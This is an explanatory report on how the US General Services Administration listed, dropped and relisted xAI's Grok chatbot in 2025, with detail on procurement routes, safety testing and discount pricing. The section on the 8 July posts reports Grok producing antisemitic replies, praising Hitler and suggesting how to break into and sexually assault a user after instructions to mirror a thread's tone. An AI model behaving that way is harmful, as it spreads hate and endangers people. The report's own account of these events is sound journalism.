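# How the US General Services Administration dropped xAI's Grok and then restored it, 2025

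## How federal agencies buy AI tools, and what Grok posted in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk owns. People use it privately, and on Musk's social network X they can also summon it into a public thread by tagging @grok. In the summer of 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, first offered Grok to federal agencies, then stopped offering it, then offered it again. The sequence ran as follows:

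- In June 2025 Grok joined GSA's purchasing list.
- On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them in praise of Hitler.
- By mid-August Grok had gone from the list.
- By 29 August it was back.
- On 25 September GSA announced an agreement that offered Grok to every agency for 42 cents.

A catalogue entry for Grok appeared, disappeared and reappeared in the summer of 2025. The entry allowed agencies to buy Grok, but it does not show that any agency bought it or that staff used it. Accounts of the episode often confuse the entry with four other arrangements, each with its own rules and approving authority.

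### The separate routes into an agency

The catalogue is the Multiple Award Schedule, or "the schedule". According to GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* page, it is a long-term, governmentwide contract through which commercial companies sell to the government at fair and reasonable prices. By GSA's count, it covers over 11 million products and services. Agencies can order them directly from the contractor or through GSA Advantage, an online shop that lists what is on the schedule.

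A GSA schedule contract runs for five years, with options to extend it to twenty. Before awarding one, GSA officers review the seller's finances, past performance, integrity and business ethics, and prices. GSA's guidance on these checks does not call for testing how a chatbot answers questions. But when GSA added three other companies' chatbots to the schedule in August 2025, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs its purchasing arm, said the agency was focused on models that prioritise truthfulness and "freedom from ideological bias". The announcement gave no method for measuring either.

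Agencies buy Grok through Carahsoft, a company that resells information technology to government and holds its own schedule contract. So the seller whose finances and ethics GSA vets is primarily Carahsoft, and adding or removing Grok changes the products available on Carahsoft's contract.

A OneGov agreement changes the price an agency pays, but not the steps it must follow to buy. GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025 to deal directly with software makers, whose products agencies had historically bought through resellers. So far the strategy has mostly produced steep, temporary discounts. GSA's *OneGov IT* page lists Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency for twelve months, and the research tool Perplexity at 25 cents. Most of the offers run through the schedule, and many of the early ones still go through resellers. An agency that wants one must still obtain quotes, document the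 order and satisfy its own approval rules. *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, an article in the federal technology trade publication FedScoop, cites sources who said the deals seemed designed to push agencies to authorise the tools faster.

USAi is GSA's own platform, which it opened to all agencies in August 2025 so that their staff could try chat, coding and summarising tools at no cost before deciding what to buy. GSA developed it from GSAi, a tool it had built for internal use, and launched it as a six-month trial under written understandings with partner agencies. The models at launch came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to GovCIO Media's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*.

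Entry to USAi does depend on how a model behaves. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that his team approves families of models based on a set of evaluations, and that it would take the results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 to a safety board. A product can therefore be on the schedule but not on USAi, or the reverse. FedScoop's *Elon Musk's Grok is now working with the US government* reports that in July, before USAi opened, GSA's programmers were discussing on the code-sharing site GitHub how to add Grok to a testing area connected with GSAi, and that two sources said Grok was already approved for GSAi itself. Those discussions concerned testing inside GSA and did not depend on a purchase by any other agency.

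FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews the security of cloud services so that agencies can rely on a common assessment of whether their data will be safe. Authorisation does not commit the government to buying a service, and each agency must still give its own permission before the service runs on its systems. The review does not cover whether a chatbot's answers are accurate or decent. GSA can also agree a discount before a service is authorised. Its announcement of the September agreement described an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that meet FedRAMP and Defense Department security levels, which suggests that the 42-cent version did not come with them (GSA, 2025). On 31 December, GSA (2025) still expected the first three authorisations from a FedRAMP fast track for chatbots to come in January 2026.

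The last route is a contract that a department signs for itself. The Defense Department has its own buying authority and can hire an AI company without GSA. Such a contract does not make the product available to other agencies through the catalogue, and removing the product from the catalogue does not end the contract.

### The posts of 8 July

On 4 July 2025 Musk wrote on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference. The post followed weeks of complaints from Musk that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In June Musk had asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is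 a man.

Over the holiday weekend, xAI also changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each user's question. xAI published this prompt, so outsiders could read the new lines. One instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided, as Fortune (2025) noted, that evidence supported them.

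Grok published the posts that caused the scandal on Tuesday 8 July. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which Czopek calls a troll account, had described children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok's reply pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. CBS News reported that when several users asked for an explanation, Grok answered that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, it replied "Adolf Hitler, no question". In a further reply, it said the method was to round people up, strip their rights and use camps.

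Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", the name by which the episode is now generally known. Besides the antisemitic posts, Grok gave detailed suggestions over the same hours for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. In one reply it attributed the change in its posts to Musk, whose "recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". That reply was widely shared, but it is weak evidence of what xAI had changed, because a chatbot generates descriptions of its own programming the same way it generates any other text.

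xAI's staff deleted several of the posts the same day. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time the Grok account called them an error "from an earlier model iteration", Czopek records, and an hour later it announced that xAI had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That evening the company also froze the bot's public account, though users could still talk to it privately, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported for CNN. On 9 July Musk offered a first diagnosis: Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Later that day xAI released Grok 4, a newer model whose launch it had planned before the incident.

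### xAI's explanation

xAI apologized late on Friday 11 July, Pacific time, in a thread on Grok's account. "We deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced," the company wrote. It then gave a fairly detailed technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

The trouble began, by this account, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated a code path "upstream" of the @grok bot, roughly meaning software that prepares the language model's input. The update added a block of retired instructions back into the bot's working instructions. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. They then ran ablations, removing one component at a time to see which mattered, and traced the behaviour to three of the old lines. The first instructed Grok to tell it like it is and be "not afraid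 to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

Each line looks fairly harmless on its own. But xAI wrote that in threads that already contained extremist posts, the lines led the bot to prioritize matching the thread over answering responsibly or refusing, and so to reinforce any hate speech there. The old instructions stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. xAI then deleted them, reworked the system, simulated the threads that had set off the worst replies, and promised to publish the new prompt.

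Two of Grok's instructions are easy to confuse because both mention political correctness. One, in the public prompt over the holiday weekend, told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the other, from the retired block, told it not to be afraid to offend. xAI blamed the retired instruction, and the newer one was not among the three lines it named as causes. But xAI also removed the newer line from the public prompt on the evening of 8 July. The timing gives xAI's account some support, since the newer line had been in place for at least a day before the upstream update, and the worst output came within hours of that update. Both instructions may still have contributed. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

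In August xAI repeated the explanation in a letter to House members who had written to complain. Jewish Insider obtained a copy, in which Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the bug was in the bot's connection to X, that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that other services using the model were unaffected.

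This part mattered most to federal buyers, because agencies would be buying access to the model and not to the bot on X. If Lim was right, the product on the schedule had never malfunctioned. But by xAI's own account, a few sentences about tone and candour were enough to make an unaltered model praise Hitler, and any customer who builds on a model writes instructions of that general kind. Musk's remark about compliance does not explain all the posts, since Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The findings also rest on experiments that xAI ran on its own system. xAI had given a similar explanation in May, after Grok inserted talk of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and taxes. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to change it without review.

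### The Pentagon award of 14 July

On Monday 14 July, two days after the apology, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the department could spend under it, so the common description of a "$200 million contract" overstates what xAI had received.

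xAI published its own news the same day under the name "Grok for Government", and this is probably where much of the later confusion started. The company's post on X put two things side by side, the new defence contract and the availability of Grok through GSA, which, it wrote, allowed "every federal government department, agency, or office" to buy its products. FedScoop reported them as two separate partnerships, and they were. The defence office had used what it called its "organic acquisition authority", its own power to buy, although its announcement also mentioned a partnership with GSA to bring AI to the wider government. GSA, for its part, told Fortune (2025) that it welcomed "all American companies and models who abide by our terms and conditions".

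Neither agency's comments that week addressed the posts of 8 July. How xAI came to be among the four is also unclear. Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited reports that the company was a late addition and that nobody had considered it for such work before March 2025, according to her office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025). Her letter, sent in September after Grok had dropped off GSA's list and returned to it, asked the department for the defence contract's full scope of work. That contract had stayed in place throughout.

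## The first listing in June 2025 and its removal in August

The evidence for Grok's first weeks on the schedule is limited to a contract document, a few web pages that later changed, xAI's announcement, and accounts from GSA employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. The technology magazine Wired published the fullest account on 14 August 2025, based on internal emails and interviews with staff. FedScoop published its own checks the same week.

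### June: a sales meeting and a set of approved terms

The earliest step with a firm date is a 4 June meeting between GSA employees and xAI representatives. A source who confirmed the meeting to FedScoop said Musk did not attend. Wired also described a meeting in early June. According to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract*, which retells Wired's report, it lasted two hours and GSA's leaders left keen to bring Grok into the agency's internal systems. An employee involved in the discussions told Wired that staff kept asking the leaders whether they were sure, and that the leaders replied "we gotta have Grok".

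FedScoop's source could be one of the people who spoke to Wired, so the two reports may not be independent. FedScoop also found an xAI service agreement on Carahsoft's website, with a file that included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25".

xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, a June 2025 version on Carahsoft's site, matches FedScoop's description. It is a commercial contract with edits for government buyers. Fees follow the GSA price list. If xAI wants separate terms for unreleased test features, it must send them to GSA's contracting officer for review. Nobody may train AI models on government data without written permission from the contracting officer at the agency that placed the order. One clause, just after xAI's promise to cover customers against intellectual property claims, contains only the word "Reserved". A commercial version would probably have the customer make a similar promise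 to xAI there, and federal agencies generally cannot accept open-ended liabilities of that kind.

The approval therefore shows that GSA and xAI had settled the legal terms by 26 June, but not that anyone at GSA had tested the product. Under the agreement, xAI does not warrant the accuracy of Grok's output, and customers must check it themselves. They also may not use tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" the service, which could hinder an agency that wanted to find out how the chatbot behaves.

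The exact day Grok joined the catalogue is uncertain. Wired reports that it was on the schedule by the end of June, before the antisemitic posts of 8 July, and the approval mark is consistent with that. Later evidence also supports Grok having been listed: xAI's announcement in July, an archived page on Carahsoft's site, and an internal GSA email from late August containing a demand that Grok "go back on the schedule", as quoted in Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*.

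### July: the GitHub page and xAI's announcement

While the listing went ahead, GSA's programmers were trying to get Grok running for their own tests. On Thursday 10 July, FedScoop's *Grok for gov?* described a public GitHub page for a project named "10x-ai-sandbox", apparently the work of GSA and its in-house technology group. Several GSA staff discussed the model in a section headed "Introduce Grok 3". A post from Tuesday 8 July, the day of the posts on X, showed an apparent GSA employee struggling to access Grok 3 for testing.

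FedScoop connected the page to GSA partly by matching names on it to people who worked there. GSA did not dispute the connection, and a spokesperson said the agency was evaluating "several top-tier AI solutions". By 11 July the page was gone and its address led to an error message. FedScoop first reported that the page disappeared after its story appeared, then wrote in August that the page disappeared after FedScoop had questioned GSA. Both accounts can be true, and neither establishes who took the page down or why.

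The same story reported that Grok had won approval for GSAi. An official with no knowledge of that decision said that adding a model to GSAi was like adding an option to a menu and did not make it a great model to use.

xAI announced its government business four days later. The version on its website, xAI (2025), advertised Grok 4, custom models for national security work and engineers with security clearances. It also described xAI's products as "available to purchase" through the GSA schedule. So by the company's own word the listing had survived the scandal by at least six days. xAI also wrote there that every agency could now "access" the products, though in the post on X that FedScoop quoted it had used the verb "purchase", which is closer to what a listing provides.

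### August: the removal

Wired reported that GSA's leaders initially kept pursuing Grok after the posts. "The week after Grok went MechaHitler", one employee said, they were asking "Where are we on Grok?" The employee recalled the staff's reaction as "Do you not read a newspaper?"

Belanger (2025), summarising the emails and interviews for Ars Technica in *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*, wrote that GSA's leadership had rushed staff to make Grok available and then abruptly decided to drop it from the contract offering. According to Wired, staff were told to remove Grok shortly before GSA announced arrangements with xAI's competitors in early August.

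On 5 August GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule, in a release that did not mention xAI. On 6 August GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. On 12 August GSA (2025) offered Claude at the same price to all three branches of government. Wired also counted Google and Box, which sells document management software, among the new partners.

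A GSA spokesperson explained the difference between a schedule listing and a partnership to the Washington Examiner for *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. ChatGPT Enterprise had been listed at $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Under the partnership, the agency would pay $1, however many users it had. In the first week of August, both a listing and a partnership were available to OpenAI. xAI had been listed since June and was expecting a similar partnership, but by the end of that week it had neither.

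Some GSA workers disliked the new deals for reasons unrelated to Grok. Belanger reports that they told Wired a price of $1 "amounts to a gift from a tech company". One complained that the partnerships had been arranged so quickly that it wasn't clear whom to send the dollar to. Grok had been moving through the process at a similar speed. GSA may not have carefully documented its reasons for including or excluding any one company.

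FedScoop's checks are the best evidence for the removal because they do not rely on anyone's memory. An archived copy of Carahsoft's xAI page included a federal offering through GSA. By mid-August, the live page listed only an offering for state and local governments, and the reseller's site no longer mentioned xAI's procurement contract. These changes show that the removal happened between the date of the archived copy and mid-August, but not on which day. On 14 August, Belanger found that xAI's own government page still advertised the GSA route. Neither xAI nor Carahsoft commented to FedScoop before publication.

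GSA responded with a general statement about its approach to AI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was evaluating "a broad range of AI models" and treating all companies equally, and that the pace of approvals depended on "provider readiness" as well as its own standards. The spokesperson said a model's absence did not amount to "exclusion or a final determination", but did not mention Grok or the July posts, or acknowledge that GSA had removed anything, although Grok had been on the list in July.

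### Why GSA removed Grok

GSA has never said that it dropped Grok because the chatbot praised Hitler, though that is the popular explanation. Two GSA workers told Wired they believed it. (The Independent calls them "company employees", which could suggest that they worked for xAI.) Belanger reported their belief but called the actual cause unclear. The workers' belief carries some weight because they handled the project, but it is weaker evidence than hearing the reason from the person who made the decision.

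The timing only partly supports the explanation that the posts led to xAI's removal. If the posts alone had been enough, GSA would probably have acted in the week of 8 July. Instead its leaders asked for progress, and about four weeks passed before GSA announced deals with xAI's rivals but not with xAI. Something else probably happened in between, or the posts took time to have an effect.

Several things may explain why GSA dropped Grok. Staff had been raising objections, and Belanger infers that internal pushback halted the effort. Pressure from Congress was also growing. FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok's use in government* reported that Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to GSA about Grok on 25 July. They objected to fast-tracking a technology that had a "demonstrably inaccurate and offensive bias" and stood to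 benefit Musk financially. They asked for GSA's communications with xAI and the Defense Department, the full history of the vanished GitHub page, and the financial disclosures of everyone at GSA who was evaluating xAI's models. GSA's leadership also changed that week. Stephen Ehikian stopped serving as acting head, and by 5 August Michael Rigas held the post. No reporting connects the change to Grok, but the people who pressed for Grok in June and July may not have been the people who dropped it.

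The approaching announcements may have mattered most. A catalogue entry under a reseller's contract attracts little notice, but in a press release on 5 August GSA promised models that put truthfulness and accuracy first. Including Grok would have invited reporters to ask whether it met that standard. This is an inference from the dates, but it accounts for the leaders' continued interest in July and their sudden change of mind.

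GSA's statement points towards an unfinished safety review as the reason for the removal. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* reported that Zach Whitman's team at GSA had still not finished evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4 around the start of August. That accounts well for Grok's absence from USAi when the platform opened. It explains the removal from the schedule poorly, because the review governed which models GSA approved for its own platform, and Grok had joined the schedule in June without passing it.

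Whitman's account is also hard to reconcile with the July report that Grok already had approval for GSAi, since approval was supposed to follow the evaluations. FedScoop's sources may have been wrong about the approval, or it may have come under an older, looser process, since GSA had only recently set up its safety team.

The review and the posts could both be part of the explanation. Whitman acknowledged the controversy when discussing the tests, and a GSA official said in September that the safety team had tried to reproduce the reported problems, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. GSA may have set Grok aside until it knew whether the behaviour would recur. If so, it could have said that in August, but it chose to make a general statement about all models.

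On 5 June, the day after GSA met xAI, Donald Trump and Musk fell out in public. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The threat led to government scrutiny of about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which KSL's *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*, a Reuters story, described as preparation for possible retaliation.

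The Wall Street Journal later reported that GSA's Josh Gruenbaum had asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies for details of their SpaceX contracts. An Investing.com summary, *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), dates the request to 9 June. DePaolo, in *Trump Aides Looked Into Killing Contracts With Elon Musk’s SpaceX*, also puts it four days after Trump's 5 June post, but misdates the post to 6 June. The agencies concluded that most of the work was too important to cut.

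So the official in charge of the schedule was gathering information on Musk's contracts in the same month that his agency listed Musk's chatbot. This makes a political motive plausible. The main weakness of that explanation is the timing. GSA approved xAI's terms on 26 June, 17 days after the request went out, even though any reason the feud gave it to keep Grok from federal buyers already existed.

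The feud resurfaced closer to the removal. On 23 July a reporter for the news site NOTUS asked Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, whether Trump supported agencies contracting with Musk's AI company. "I don't think so, no," Leavitt replied. The next day Trump denied any plan to destroy Musk's companies by taking away their subsidies and wrote that he wanted Musk "to THRIVE", according to NOTUS's *Trump Denies Speculation He May Cancel Contracts With Elon Musk’s AI Company*. For the feud to explain the removal, someone at GSA would have had to act on Leavitt's remark after Trump had publicly contradicted it, or on a private instruction that no reporter has found. Either is possible, since the administration's positions on Musk could change overnight.

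The posts are the most likely reason for the removal, with the early-August announcements determining its timing. The review probably gave GSA a respectable way to describe the decision. The political explanation has the least evidence, though a single email could change that, because much of what happened inside GSA is still known only through one magazine's sources.

### What xAI lost

xAI lost a planned discount partnership with GSA, which the two had not announced, and an entry in a catalogue. Several accounts describe a larger loss. Belanger's article opens by saying that xAI "apparently lost a government contract", and The Independent wrote of "a huge federal contract" that the administration was close to giving xAI.

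The contract behind that entry belongs to the reseller Carahsoft, not xAI. Carahsoft's *xAI Government Procurement Contracts* shows that the schedule contract began in August 2018, years before xAI existed, and runs to August 2028 whether or not Grok is on it. None of the August reports names an agency that had bought Grok through the listing or an order that GSA cancelled.

The word "huge" probably comes partly from the separate Pentagon award, which xAI had announced in the same sentence as the GSA listing. Belanger also wrote, incorrectly, that xAI had announced its products "would soon be available" through GSA, but xAI's announcement described them as already available. Belanger's wording implies that GSA merely declined to add a new product in August, when it had removed one that agencies could already order.

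## The return to the purchasing list and the 42-cent agreement

GSA brought Grok back in two steps, which many accounts treat as one. Grok was back on the schedule by Friday 29 August 2025, and GSA announced the 42-cent OneGov agreement on 25 September. The steps came about four weeks apart, whereas OpenAI had gone through the same two on consecutive days in early August, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). The evidence for the relisting comes mostly from a leaked email, while GSA and Carahsoft published the terms of the discount.

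### The email about the White House

In an email that Wired obtained and reported on 29 August, Josh Gruenbaum, GSA's purchasing chief, told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". He added that this should cover "all of their products we had previously (3 & 4)" and asked someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. Engadget's summary of Wired's report dated the emails only to the previous week, which would be roughly 18 to 24 August. Carahsoft's contract changed to include xAI the following week. By the morning of 29 August, both Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on GSA Advantage.

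*White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk's "MechaHitler" AI*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, gave the same sequence. It also relied on Wired, so it does not independently confirm the email.

Gruenbaum's wording confirms that Grok had been on the schedule and that GSA had taken it off, a point GSA's spokesperson had avoided in mid-August. He attributed the instruction to the White House, but nobody has reported who there gave it. "Per the WH" could mean an order from Trump or a call from an aide, and Gruenbaum may have presented something looser as an order to get staff moving. The published lines include no reason for the reversal, which Engadget called unexplained.

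Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, reported for Fortune that Trump and Musk shook hands at a memorial service in Arizona on 21 September, and that this was their first conversation since their split. Grok had been back on the list for three weeks by then, so a reconciliation, the obvious explanation for the relisting, would have had to begin in private.

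The email is also weak evidence about the removal. If the White House could order Grok back onto the schedule, it could presumably have ordered it off, which slightly supports the political explanation. But it is equally plausible that GSA dropped Grok on its own and the White House then overruled it.

Landymore's headline overstates the instruction, which was only to restore some products to a catalogue.

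### How Grok 4 came to be listed "previously"

In the email, Gruenbaum counted Grok 4 among the products GSA had before, which does not fit the usual chronology. Grok joined the schedule by the end of June, but xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so the June entry can't have offered it.

Carahsoft most likely added Grok 4 in July, between the model's release and the removal. It could have done so by modifying its contract, which is how xAI returned in August. From 14 July, xAI was also advertising Grok 4 alongside the option to buy through GSA. Derek B. Johnson, writing that week in the cybersecurity publication CyberScoop, took xAI to mean that Grok for Government "would be added" to the schedule. That would fit a second addition in July, although xAI's own page described its products as already available.

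Gruenbaum's wording may also have been imprecise. GSA's evaluators were testing Grok 3 and Grok 4 together that August, and someone who had heard about both models for weeks could easily assume that both had been on the list. A dated product list from July would show which explanation is right. If the first is, GSA was offering Grok 4 within about a month of its release and before its own evaluators had finished testing it.

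### GSA's safety review

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the testing method in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. The team first ran a model without a system prompt to see how it behaved "in a neutral fashion". It next added a system prompt, then a "negative system prompt", presumably instructions meant to bring out bad behaviour. The team wanted to attack the model from as many angles as possible.

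This design made sense for Grok in particular because xAI had blamed the July posts on a few lines of instruction, which a test of the bare model could have missed. The negative prompt came closer to the conditions on X, but the bot on X also took in whole threads of other people's posts, through software that xAI blamed for the failure. GSA was getting its models from commercial cloud services and running them inside its own infrastructure. Whitman noted that Grok 3 had become available on Microsoft's cloud, which gave the team a way to study it. So GSA was probably testing something close to what an agency would buy, but rather different from the bot that had written the July posts.

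Whitman described the exercise as measurement and would not speculate about deploying Grok. The team had performance measures and standards for harm. A GSA-affiliated programmer was also building a testing tool on GitHub called ViolentUTF, whose guide covered toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it was testing models' capacity to spread misinformation.

On 25 September, the day of the discount announcement, an unnamed GSA official described the finished analysis to FedScoop. The safety team and data scientists from the Office of the Chief Data Officer had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, trying to reproduce the reported behaviour, testing for systemic bias and looking for the root cause. The team gave its results to the chief data officer's office, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines. The official added that GSA was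 still monitoring the models and running safety benchmarks.

FedScoop reported the official's conclusion but not whether the team had reproduced the posts, what biases it found or what it thought the cause was. The conclusion also covered only Grok 4. Grok 3 had returned to GSA Advantage in August, and the new agreement included a third model, Grok 4 Fast, but the official reported no finding on either.

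It is also unclear who made the decision. Whitman had said in August that the results would go to a safety board, but the official described a decision by the chief data officer's office. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) shows that the agency's chief AI officer is also its chief data officer, so by the official's account Whitman's own office judged the results. The plan also describes a board of senior executives that oversees the AI safety team, which may be the board Whitman meant. One seat belongs to either the commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, Gruenbaum's post, or the deputy. Gruenbaum, who had relayed the instruction to relist Grok, could therefore sit on the board overseeing the team that was testing it. No report suggests that Gruenbaum interfered with the tests.

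Nobody has given an end date for the review, so it is unclear whether GSA relisted Grok before or after the review finished. In mid-August a GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that the evaluation was "ongoing", and Gruenbaum emailed staff about a week later. If the review came first, the team must have finished it in those few days, and Gruenbaum could have cited it in his email, which would have been a stronger argument than citing the White House.

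After the September agreement, Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* reported that Grok was still missing from USAi because internal safety testing was ongoing. This seems to conflict with the official's statement that Grok 4 could be used. Perhaps GSA had stricter requirements for a platform it ran itself, or perhaps the remaining tests concerned the newer model. Either way, the relisting probably came before the review ended, which the schedule's rules allowed.

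GSA appears never to have published the results. In October 2025, advocacy groups asked for them to be published, FedScoop reported. In March 2026, Senator Warren asked the defence secretary for a summary of the concerns in GSA's analysis, which suggests that the analysis was still not public (Warren, 2026).

### What an agency got for 42 cents

The agreement of 25 September covered Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper reasoning model, but not Grok 3. GSA set the price at 42 cents per organisation for 18 months, until March 2027. xAI promised training and dedicated engineers to help agencies use the models. Agencies could also upgrade to FedRAMP-level subscriptions, which had more features and allowed more requests in a given time. Musk chose 42 cents as a reference to the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Roytburg cites.

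The reseller Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov* gives the offer period as 17 September 2025 to 14 March 2027 and the normal list price as $360 per annual licence. An agency or department places a single order for unlimited seats, so it can give accounts to its whole staff for the same 42 cents. The page cites a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a private-sector audit of a company's security controls that does not replace FedRAMP.

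Carahsoft's dates for the offer are not quite consistent. It describes a subscription of at least 18 months, but the period it lists is a few days shorter than that and began eight days before GSA announced the offer. An agency that ordered in mid-2026 would get well under a year, unless Carahsoft extended the end date. Another line, read literally, limits the discount to contracts awarded or modified "on or before September 17th, 2025", which would have closed the offer before it was public. That must be a drafting error, since GSA was still advertising the price in November 2026.

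For a department that wants Grok for 10,000 employees, the sum at list price over 18 months is:

10,000 licences × $360 a year × 1.5 years = $5,400,000

Under the agreement the department pays $0.42 in total, or about four thousandths of a cent per person, compared with $540 per person without it. Carahsoft advertises a 99% discount, but 99% off would still leave a bill of $54,000.

The $5.4 million is the maximum saving. A large department would normally negotiate below list price, and few would buy 10,000 licences for a product their staff had never tried. Security reviews and connecting Grok to an agency's systems also cost money, regardless of the licence price.

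Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) has a misleading title, because the agreement set a price for Grok but did not clear it to run on any agency's systems.

### How the price compared with rivals' offers

GSA called xAI's offer its cheapest and longest for AI to date, though it was the cheapest only among offers that weren't free. Roytburg notes that GSA had announced free access to Meta's Llama models three days earlier. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* reported that Microsoft's Copilot was free for up to 12 months to government customers on its G5 plan.

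xAI's closest competitors all charged something. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* gives their opening prices, and GSA's *Buy SI*, a page that GSA last updated on 25 November 2026, gives the later ones. ("SI" is for "super intelligence", GSA's new label for AI products.) Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies meter use.

| Product | Opening offer, 2025 | Offer in November 2026 |
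|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency through 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 per agency for one year | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 per agency for one year | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |

In 2025 an agency could have taken all four offers for $2.89, so the price differences were too small to have influenced anyone's choice. How long the offers lasted mattered more. The $1 offers from OpenAI and Anthropic ran out in 2026, and from 1 October GSA replaced OpenAI's with half-price charges based on use and no minimum order. xAI's flat price continues for more than five months after that date. An agency that wanted to avoid a metered bill in the winter of 2026 could still get a flat price of under 50 cents from xAI or Google.

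### The argument over near-free offers

The argument for these offers is that agencies can learn what a product is good for before they spend much money on it. Lawrence Hale, who helps run technology purchasing at GSA, told FedScoop that the agency deliberately made the early deals temporary to lower the barrier to entry. Geoffrey Sage of NASA's procurement office called OneGov "tremendous" for proving value, in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), and GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said at the same event that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts. Gruenbaum told the Wall Street Journal that offering several models at once promotes competition, because a useful new feature in one encourages the other companies to match it.

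GSA also says the AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion and extended access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That works out to about $400 per employee, close to the list price of a year's Grok licence. This suggests that GSA multiplied something like list prices by the number of people with access, though its announcement does not explain the method. If so, the figure, like the $5.4 million above, counts as savings a great deal of money that agencies would never have spent.

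Critics expect the costs to come later. Jessica Tillipman, who specialises in procurement law at George Washington University, argues that a nominal price makes adoption look low-risk while agencies come to depend on the product and lose bargaining power. She concedes that the deals may not tie an agency to one product technically, but worries that staff who have built months of work around a chatbot will resist moving. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Federal purchasing rules contain a warning about the same tactic, in which a seller bids below cost to get in and recovers the money once the buyer depends on it.

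Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, made the point more bluntly, telling FedScoop that vendors want agencies to build their workflows on the product so that the agencies can't get out when $1 a year becomes "a million dollars a minute". Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency paying full price for its licences would also have to pay for integration and maintenance. Her reply answers the complaint about hidden costs but not Tillipman's objection, which concerns the price of the licences at renewal.

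The critics have the stronger argument on that question. Smeltzer herself said prices would "eventually increase". OpenAI's new terms are milder than Horton predicted, since an agency can leave at any time and pays only for what it uses. But the agency's bill now rises with use, and its staff formed their habits while the product was almost free.

The renewal price for Grok is unknown. Carahsoft's *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government*, the purchase guide for agencies, gives no price after 14 March 2027, whereas Google's terms stated that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. The only published figure for Grok is the list price, at which 10,000 licences would cost $3.6 million a year.

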